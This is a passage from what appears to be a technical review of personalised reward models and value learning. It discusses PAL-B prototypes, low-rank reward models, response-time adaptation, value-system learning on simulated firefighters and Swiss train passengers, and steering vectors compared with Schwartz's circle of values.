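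The experiment with real image preferences uses Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of over 500,000 comparisons between images generated from the same prompt. On the part of the test set that doesn't overlap with PickScore's training data, PAL-B is 70.5% accurate and PickScore, the best earlier model, is 68.0% accurate. PAL-B trains 6.3 million parameters on one consumer graphics card, whereas PickScore has 986 million parameters and needed eight data-centre cards. PAL-B still has to run the large image model that supplies its embeddings, so the saving is in training.

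But Chen and colleagues used only one prototype here, so every rater has the same reward and the result does not test personalisation. It is still evidence that a small network on good embeddings makes a competitive reward model.

To test personalisation on images, they again created the disagreement themselves. They divided 234 Pick-a-Pic users into two equal groups, then added blue and red filters to some of the images so that one group appeared to prefer cold tones and the other warm ones. With the strongest mix of filtered images, PAL-B predicted 95.2% of choices, while a model with one shared reward predicted 75.4%.

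A third dataset uses simulated raters, who judge statements from Anthropic, written to match or contradict particular personas, such as someone interested in art or in mathematics. Each rater has one persona and agrees with exactly the statements that fit it. With 10,000 raters per persona and up to 1,000 answers each, accuracy approaches 100% when the number of prototypes reaches the true number of personas, which ranges from two to six. Fitting a new rater takes more answers as the number of prototypes grows, because there are more weights to estimate for each rater.

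However, Chen and colleagues found in simulations with known ideal points that extra prototypes can reduce accuracy if each rater gives too few answers.

### Why the datasets show so little disagreement

Chen and colleagues argue that existing datasets hide disagreement because of how developers collect them. Raters usually follow a strict rubric, so their answers reflect the rubric more than their own preferences. Some projects also select raters who agree with the researchers. The Reddit summaries project kept only raters who agreed well enough, and another project used agreement as a hiring criterion.

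Pick-a-Pic shows this effect. Its training set has 12,487 image pairs that more than one user judged, and users disagreed on only 701 of them (5.6%). In the validation and test sets, they disagreed on none of 2,714 pairs. A model with several prototypes can hardly beat a model with one when the test contains no disagreements to predict.

This explains why Chen and colleagues had to construct their own disagreements, but it also limits what they can conclude. All the evidence that prototypes help comes from differences the researchers built into the data, and those differences are simpler than the ones between people who disagree about how cautious an answer should be. The raters in these datasets fall into a few distinct groups. The weights are designed for people who lie between the prototypes, and only the simulations contain such people.

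### What the learned distance means

It would be convenient if each axis of the latent space stood for a value, so that engineers could find the caution axis and move the ideal point along it. But nothing in the training ties a value to an axis. If R is any rotation,

‖Rf(z) − Rf(u)‖ = ‖f(z) − f(u)‖,

so the rotated space gives exactly the same distances and predictions. Rotating the example by 45 degrees, for instance, moves a response at (1, 1) to (√2, 0). Its surplus of detail and surplus of caution now appear as a single number on the first axis, and the choices can't show which pair of axes is the right one.

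Engineers could still look for a direction that corresponds to caution by editing responses to be more cautious and measuring how they move in the latent space. The name "caution" would then come from the edited examples, not from the preference data. The number of latent dimensions doesn't indicate the number of values either, since varying it from 4 to 64 on the persona data made little difference to PAL-B's accuracy.

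The prototypes can be just as hard to interpret. Suppose every rater in the worked example has a weight between 0.25 and 0.75. Prototypes at (1, 0.5) and (3, 1.5) would then fit as well as the original ones if the weights were adjusted. A rater with a weight of 0.5 would keep it, but one at 0.75 would move to 1. A rater's weight therefore depends on the choice of prototypes as well as on the rater's preferences.

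A more basic problem is that a sufficiently flexible f can turn any reward into a distance. The four responses in the first example have squared distances of 4, 8, 4.6 and 1.4 from the ideal. We could place them on a line at the square roots of those numbers, 2, 2.83, 2.14 and 1.18, with the ideal at zero. This model predicts the same choices as the original M but gives very different distances between responses. Responses a and c, for example, are 0.14 apart on the line and 1.18 apart under M. Both models fit one rater's choices perfectly, so we can't conclude from a good fit that either metric is right.

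Chen and colleagues note in the preprint that the reward is a proxy and not a real distance function, but they still describe f as capturing a shared human sense of similarity. They could test this by collecting triplet comparisons and checking the answers against distances in the latent space. None of their experiments does this. Choices by raters with different ideal points would also constrain the distances, just as measurements from several positions help to locate an object. This works only if the raters really disagree and f isn't flexible enough to fit each of them separately.

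### Personalising without a distance

Later work often keeps PAL's weights without using its distances. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes a version of PAL that scores each response by its dot product with the rater's profile instead of its distance from it. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses a version that predicts the weights from the person's five most recent posts, so a new user doesn't have to answer any comparisons first.

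*LoRe* (2025) makes no use of distances at all. It assumes that everyone's reward is a combination of a few shared rewards. If z is again a response's embedding, the reward for rater i is

zᵀVwᵢ,

where the columns of V are the shared directions and wᵢ holds the rater's weights. The matrix of all raters' reward directions then has low rank, hence the name. *LoRe* treats PAL-B as a special case of its own model, which fits the earlier observation that a PAL-B score is a weighted average of K rewards.

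*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) builds on this approach by separating what raters share from where they differ, so researchers can study each part on its own. This is closer to the purpose of a value metric than prediction alone, although the parts still need interpreting. Like PAL's axes, the columns of V are not unique. Replacing V with VB and each wᵢ with B⁻¹wᵢ, for any invertible matrix B, leaves every reward unchanged unless the method restricts the weights or directions.

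*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) directly compares PAL, LoRe and PReF, the reward factorisation method mentioned earlier, using the same frozen embeddings and about 2.8 million parameters for each. It reports that its own ranking model beats all three on every dataset. PAL has two prototypes, while LoRe has eight shared directions and PReF has sixteen, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using distances. A cleaner test would give the methods the same number of components and change only the form of the score.

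### Adapting from examples in the prompt

PAL and the low-rank models both have to fit weights for each new rater. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) instead trains a transformer to read a few of the rater's choices and predict the next one. The transformer uses no prototypes, and its parameters don't change for new raters. The method is meant to handle people unlike anyone in the training data, whom PAL can represent poorly because it places everyone within the convex hull of its prototypes.

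If each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, a simplified transformer can provably remain biased however many yes/no answers it reads. The network averages the feature differences between the options, with each difference's sign set by the person's choice, then applies a fixed linear map. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this average is a nonlinear function of the person's weights, so no linear map can recover the weights for everyone.

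Sun and colleagues conclude that even expressive transformers cannot adapt from binary choices alone, but their proof covers only a single-layer transformer of one simplified kind. Under their assumptions, ordinary logistic regression on the same answers would recover the weights given enough varied comparisons, so the failure comes from the simplified network rather than from a lack of information in the choices.

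Their remedy is to record how long each choice takes, because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. In the standard model of decision times that they use, the difference in reward between two options is

½ × (average choice) / (average response time),

where a choice counts as +1 for one option and −1 for the other. If the difference is 1, the average choice is 0.46 and the average time is 0.23 in the model's units, and half their ratio is 1. At a difference of 4, the averages are 0.96 and 0.12. The ratio is proportional to the reward difference, so the linear map now works.

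In simulations, response times raised a small language model's accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of raters from 69% to 88%, but lowered it slightly on familiar ones, from 93% to 91%. Sun and colleagues also used data from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods. With 16 example choices, accuracy on unfamiliar people rose from 63% to 71%. They did not test PAL on either dataset, so it isn't known whether their method handles people outside the convex hull better than PAL does in practice.

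Response times may also be less informative for AI responses than for food. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that these times can be difficult to measure reliably. A rater who takes two minutes to compare two long answers may also have spent most of that time reading.

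## Named values with learned weights: the value systems of groups

PAL's axes have no names because the model learns them from overall choices alone. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) instead start with a list of named values and ask raters about each one separately, as well as about their overall preference. From the answers, their method learns how well each option serves each value and how different groups weigh the values against one another.

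### Scores and weights

A grounding function gives every option e one alignment score per value:

G(e) = (A₁(e), A₂(e), …, A_d(e)).

A higher score means that the option serves that value better. A value system is a person's overall ranking of the options. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that this ranking follows from a weighted sum of the scores,

w₁A₁(e) + w₂A₂(e) + … + w_dA_d(e),

with positive weights that add up to one. Everyone in a society shares the grounding function, but the weights can differ. So people may disagree about how much safety matters, but they should mostly agree about which of two routes is safer.

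*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a driver who cares about efficiency and sustainability. The scores are negative because time and fuel count against a route. A short route through a congested city centre scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, while a slightly slower motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. If efficiency has a weight of 2 and sustainability a weight of 1, the totals are −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the motorway. The driver therefore takes the motorway, even though it scores worse on efficiency, which has the larger weight.

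Like the diagonal entries of M, these weights depend on the units of the scores. Comparisons between people are safer, because everyone's weights apply to the same scores. If one driver's ratio of weights is four times another's, it stays four times as large in any units.

### Two kinds of question

For each pair of options, the method asks "which option serves this value better?" once per value, and then "which do you prefer overall?"

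Suppose a rater gives equal weight to helpfulness, h, and caution, c, and we have only their overall choices. Scores of h + 2c and −c, also weighted equally, would predict those choices just as well, because they too add up to h + c. We can rule out these alternative scores by asking raters which response is more helpful. If one response has h = 2 and c = 0, and another has h = 1 and c = 2, raters would call the first more helpful, but h + 2c is 2 for the first and 5 for the second. Asking about each value separately ties its score to what raters mean by the word.

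These answers reveal the order of the options on each value, but not the size of the gaps. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) shows why the gaps matter. Suppose three options have scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.3, 0.3), and a person ranks them in that order. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce the ranking. If the third option moves to (0.3, 0.7), every answer about a single value stays the same, but no weights can reproduce the ranking, because the third option's total always lies between the other two.

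The method therefore learns the scores and the weights together. Among the scores that fit the answers about single values, it searches for ones that also let a weighted sum fit the overall choices. This improves the fit but makes the weighted-sum assumption harder to test, because the method can adjust the scores to suit that assumption.

In the study with the driver, raters also say how much better one option serves a value, for instance by rating both options on a scale. Enough exact answers would reveal the size of the gaps between options as well as their order.

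### Learning the values of a society

In the 2026 study of societies, an option is a whole sequence of actions, such as everything a firefighter does during one fire. A reward vector gives each action in each situation one reward per value. Adding up the rewards for a value along a sequence gives the sequence's alignment score for that value.

The algorithm alternates between two steps. It assigns each rater to the cluster whose weights best reproduce that rater's overall choices, then adjusts the shared reward vector and each cluster's weights to fit the answers better under the Bradley–Terry model. It prioritizes answers about single values by raising the penalty for getting them wrong when the scores reproduce fewer of them than at their best so far.

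More clusters can fit the raters better but make the description longer. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues look for a low value of

(1 − R) / (1 + C),

where R is the average share of overall choices that the raters' own clusters reproduce, and C is the share of pairs on which the two most similar clusters disagree. The algorithm also merges clusters whose weights are all within 0.05 of each other. Because the alternating steps can get stuck at a poor solution, it keeps several candidates and sometimes changes one at random.

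The last part is a policy, or rule for choosing actions, for each cluster. A single network learns to act on any set of weights, so entering a cluster's weights gives that cluster's policy. During training, raters keep giving feedback on the new sequences the network produces. Without this feedback, the rewards might be accurate for the original examples but wrong for the new policy's behavior.

### Simulated firefighters and drivers

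Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two small simulated environments. In one, a firefighter balances professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving lives at all costs). With equipment ready, containing the fire earns 0.8 for professionalism and 0.2 for proximity, while attacking it aggressively earns 0.6 and 0.7. Judged by these rewards alone, containing the fire is better only for someone who gives professionalism a weight above 0.71. In the other, a car balances achievement (reaching its destination), safety and comfort.

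The researchers also simulated all the raters, using 15 with five different sets of weights in the firefighter environment and 28 with 14 sets in the car environment. Every rater in an environment combined the same true scores in a weighted sum, as the method assumes. The table shows how well three methods predicted answers left out of the original dataset, averaged over ten runs. SVSL-P is the full method, SVSL is the 2025 version without further questions, and PbMORL is an earlier algorithm that doesn't look for clusters.

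| Environment | Method | Overall choices | Answers about each value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | SVSL-P | 96.8% | professionalism 96.7%, proximity 95.1% |
| Firefighters | PbMORL | 92.2% | 86.3%, 92.0% |
| Firefighters | SVSL | 91.5% | 86.0%, 85.8% |
| Car | SVSL-P | 90.8% | achievement 88.6%, safety 88.3%, comfort 74.8% |
| Car | PbMORL | 89.0% | 88.4%, 75.0%, 64.9% |
| Car | SVSL | 77.1% | 77.5%, 68.2%, 62.8% |

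In the car environment, SVSL-P is hardly better than PbMORL at predicting overall choices, but it is much better on safety and comfort. Its comfort score still does not match the raters' comfort judgments in a quarter of the pairs. Although the model predicts 91% of overall choices, a developer who relied on that score to make the car more comfortable would often be misled.

SVSL-P found four or five clusters of firefighters, close to the true five, but only four to six in the car environment, where there were 14 sets of weights. The lower count isn't necessarily a failure, because different weights often lead to nearly the same choices. Two clusters sometimes ended up with the same policy. The policies were usually good but not the best possible. In the firefighter environment, fewer than half of the clusters' policies exactly matched one of the best trade-offs between the two values.

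The number of questions is a bigger obstacle to using the method with people. With the settings that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues list, the algorithm queries 11 firefighters about 300 pairs of sequences every 500 steps, for 200,000 steps. That is 1.3 million comparisons, or 88,000 per rater, and each one requires three answers. They acknowledge that real applications would need fewer questions.

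### Real passengers

The 2025 study uses choices by real people but includes no sequences of actions or policies. In a Swiss survey, 388 people each chose between two train journeys nine times. The journeys differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assumed that passengers cared about time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort.

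The researchers constructed the answers about these values from the timetable and the fare, without asking the passengers. The quicker journey was always more time-efficient, and the cheaper one more cost-efficient. A journey counted as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. In the 28% of pairs where these two attributes conflicted, the model could give either journey the higher comfort score.

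With one set of weights for everyone, the model reproduced 80.7% of the choices and put almost all the weight on comfort. This weighting does not show that Swiss passengers care only about comfort. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that it arose from the pairs where comfort was undefined. In those pairs, training could have raised the comfort score of whichever journey people chose, even if they chose it for other reasons.

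Three clusters reproduced 84.5% of the choices. On average, about 262 passengers were in a cluster of people who cared mostly about comfort, 88 were in the time cluster, and 38 were in the cost cluster. Business travellers made up 23% of the time cluster, compared with 9% of all passengers, and shoppers made up 16% of the cost cluster, compared with 8% overall. The algorithm hadn't used trip purpose, so this is some evidence that the clusters reflect real differences.

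Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also fitted a network of the same design to overall choices alone, without questions about single values. It reproduced 96.4% of the choices, but its three internal scores agreed with the definitions of time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort only about half the time or less, which is no better than guessing. Tying the scores to named values therefore lowered the fit by about 16 percentage points. They attribute this difference to preferences that are too complex for a weighted sum of simple values, but part of it may be overfitting, because the study doesn't report a test on held-out choices.

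### What linear weights leave out

Interactions between values might explain some of that complexity. A weighted sum has a constant exchange rate between values, so if one unit of safety is worth two units of comfort in a dangerous car, it is worth the same in a very safe one. A metric on d values lets the exchange rate vary, because it has a squared term for each value and d(d − 1)/2 interaction terms. Three values have three interaction terms, and 20 values have 190.

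Suppose an editor starts with a plain answer and adds background, caveats or both. A rater likes either addition on its own. The rater finds the answer with both too long, but still better than the plain one.

| Version | Thoroughness, t | Caution, c | t + c | t + c − 1.5tc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With background | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| With caveats | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| With both | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

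No linear weights can reproduce this ranking. Since the rater prefers the answer with background to the plain one, thoroughness must have a positive weight. The answer with both background and caveats must then score higher than the one with only caveats, but the rater ranks it lower. Rescaling the two scores doesn't help, because adding background would still raise the total by the same amount whether or not the answer had caveats.

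The interaction term −1.5tc solves the problem. So does a metric whose matrix M has ones on the diagonal and 0.75 off the diagonal, with the ideal point at (4/7, 4/7). The squared distances from the ideal point are then 1.14 for the plain answer, 0.14 for each answer with one addition, and 0.64 for the answer with both.

Another solution is to add brevity to the list of values. If making both additions to the answer reduces its brevity by much more than their separate effects combined, a weighted sum of three values can reproduce the ranking. An interaction may therefore mean that the list is incomplete.

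Some interactions are harder to detect. Suppose the total is t + c + tc, so each value is worth more when the other is high. This equals (1 + t)(1 + c) − 1, which ranks every option in the same order as

log(1 + t) + log(1 + c).

That is a sum of two rescaled scores with no interaction. Questions about single values reveal only the order of the options on each value, so they can't show which scale is right. A method that can rescale the scores, as in the train study, could fit these choices perfectly with linear weights, but that fit would not rule out an interaction between the values.

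If the Bradley–Terry model holds, we could use how often people choose each option to decide between the two formulas. In the formula with the interaction, adding caveats raises the total by 1 for a plain answer and by 2 for a thorough one. In the formula with logarithms, it raises the total by 0.69 for either answer.

The simulations couldn't have revealed a failure of linear weights, because the researchers chose raters for whom such weights work. Suppose a firefighter can follow policies that score (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.4, 0.4) on the two values. Whatever the weights, the balanced policy totals 0.4 and one of the others totals at least 0.5, so no rater in the simulation could have preferred the balanced policy. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave nonlinear value systems to future work.

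### Correlated rewards

Data that developers already have might reveal the missing interactions. Many developers train language models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness and conciseness, and can easily calculate how these signals vary together. In *GEOMA*, Gupta, Srivastava and colleagues use such correlations to combine rewards. Adding two signals that measure nearly the same thing counts it twice, and when two signals conflict, the one that varies more can dominate training.

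GEOMA first "spheres" the rewards, which means transforming them so that they are uncorrelated and equally variable. If r is the list of rewards, μ their average and Σ their covariance matrix, the squared length of the transformed list is

(r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ).

This is a squared Mahalanobis distance with M = Σ⁻¹. As in Mahalanobis's comparison of skulls, the matrix comes from the spread of the data, so its off-diagonal entries describe the responses and contain no information about what people want.

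For example, suppose two signals each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The off-diagonal entry of Σ⁻¹ is then −2.2. If the correlation were −0.8, the entry would be +2.2. A developer could cause this change by sampling different responses, without any rater changing their mind. Someone who read the entries as preferences would wrongly conclude that the raters had switched from treating the signals as complements to treating them as substitutes.

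After sphering, GEOMA combines the rewards with a rule such as Nash welfare, which is based on multiplying scores, or SoftMin, which gives the most influence to the lowest score. Under both rules, the value of improving one reward depends on the others. But engineers choose the rule, and nobody has estimated it from people's trade-offs.

Gupta and colleagues report that GEOMA improved accuracy on mathematical reasoning by 1.5% on average over GDPO, a method that rescales each reward separately, and used tokens 1.5 times as efficiently. These results are evidence that accounting for correlations helps training, but they don't show how much conciseness a person would give up for a more complete answer.

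### Schwartz's circle

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged basic human values in a circle. Compatible values, such as benevolence and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare), are close together, and conflicting ones, such as self-direction and conformity, are far apart. Two studies from 2026 look for a similar structure in language models.

In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) study steering vectors, directions in a model's internal activity. Pushing the activity along one makes the model's answers express a particular value more strongly. The researchers collected about 26,000 examples, each pairing an answer that expresses a value with a neutral one, and extracted a vector for each of 20 values. They then compared the similarity of every pair of vectors with the angle between the corresponding values on the circle.

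In one nine-billion-parameter model, the similarities between the value vectors from the best method had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the circle's predictions, compared with 0.22 for the model's raw activity. After instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, the best correlation fell to 0.33. Methods that optimise a vector directly for its effect on the answers steered the model about as well, but their correlations before tuning were only 0.03 to 0.12. A vector can therefore make a model express a value even if the vector has no sensible relation to those for other values.

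Abootorabi and colleagues report a p-value below 10⁻¹³ for the best result. This probably overstates the evidence, because the 190 pairs come from only 20 vectors and so aren't independent. But they also found that steering had more predictable side effects when the vectors were closer to Schwartz's structure, strengthening values compatible with the target and weakening opposing ones.

In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) measured such side effects directly. They generated 29,568 items, each with a social situation, a value and an action that supports or violates it. Four language models judged the actions on a five-point scale before and after the researchers tried to change one value, usually by adding examples to the prompt. For each of Schwartz's ten broad values, Chen and Shen calculated how much the judgements shifted in each situation. They then calculated the rank correlation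 between the shifts for every pair of values.

Their summary measure combines all these correlations. With prompting, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.15, and attempts could differ on this measure even when they changed the target value by similar amounts. The measure would be at least 1 if it included each value's correlation with itself, so the published figures presumably leave those out. If so, the typical correlation between two different values' shifts is about 0.03 to 0.05, which means most of the shifts are nearly independent, although Chen and Shen find that the pattern is consistent with how human values are organised.

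Neither study provides the interaction terms of a value metric, because neither involves a person giving up some of one value to get more of another. Two directions in a model may be similar because the words for the two values appear in similar texts, and two judgements may shift together because the examples in a prompt affect both.

Even a perfect match with the circle would not determine the trade-offs between values. The circle partly describes a pattern across people's weights: someone who values achievement, for example, is more likely to value power too. But two people could both care a great deal about achievement and power, yet one might give up three units of power for one unit of achievement and the other only a third of a unit.

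To estimate an interaction, researchers would need people's overall choices among options that vary the two values separately and together, like the four answers in the table. They would also ask people about each value to confirm that the edits made the intended changes.

### Are preferences a good guide to values?

Nearly every method that learns from choices is open to the objection that a preference shows what someone picks but not why, so it may be a poor guide to what they value. Passengers in the train study's cost cluster had incomes about 9% below average and were 18% less likely to have a car available. Some of them may have chosen cheap journeys because they couldn't afford others. Their large weight on cost would then reflect their budget rather than a belief that saving money matters. Similarly, a business traveller whose employer pays for the ticket may care about cost as much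 as anyone when travelling at the weekend.

People may also be unable to rank some options because the values at stake have no common measure. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that preferences can be incomplete for this reason, but their data allow only three answers: the first option, the second, or indifference. If the salary for one of two jobs rises slightly, someone who was indifferent between them should now prefer that job, but someone who couldn't compare them may still be unable to choose. Recording both people as indifferent hides this difference, and a weighted sum can't represent it because it gives every option a number.

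Preferences can be evidence about values without being the same thing, and asking about each value separately makes the evidence better. A passenger can say that the train is more sustainable than the plane and still take the plane. A researcher who saw only the choice might conclude that the passenger considers flying good for the environment or has no opinion about it. Asking separately about sustainability shows that the passenger recognises the value and chose against it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues hypothesise that a model that adds up scores can reproduce the results of people's deliberation accurately enough, and they plan to test this in real situations. They don't claim that people reason by adding up scores.

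This reply works better for the scores than for the weights. The weights still come from overall choices, so they can reflect a tight budget, a habit or an employer's travel policy. Researchers could vary these circumstances, for example by asking the same passengers what they would choose if all tickets were free or if they were paying themselves. They could also ask which journey a passenger thinks they ought to take. If the weights changed with the wording or the circumstances, it would be hard to call any one set the passenger's values.
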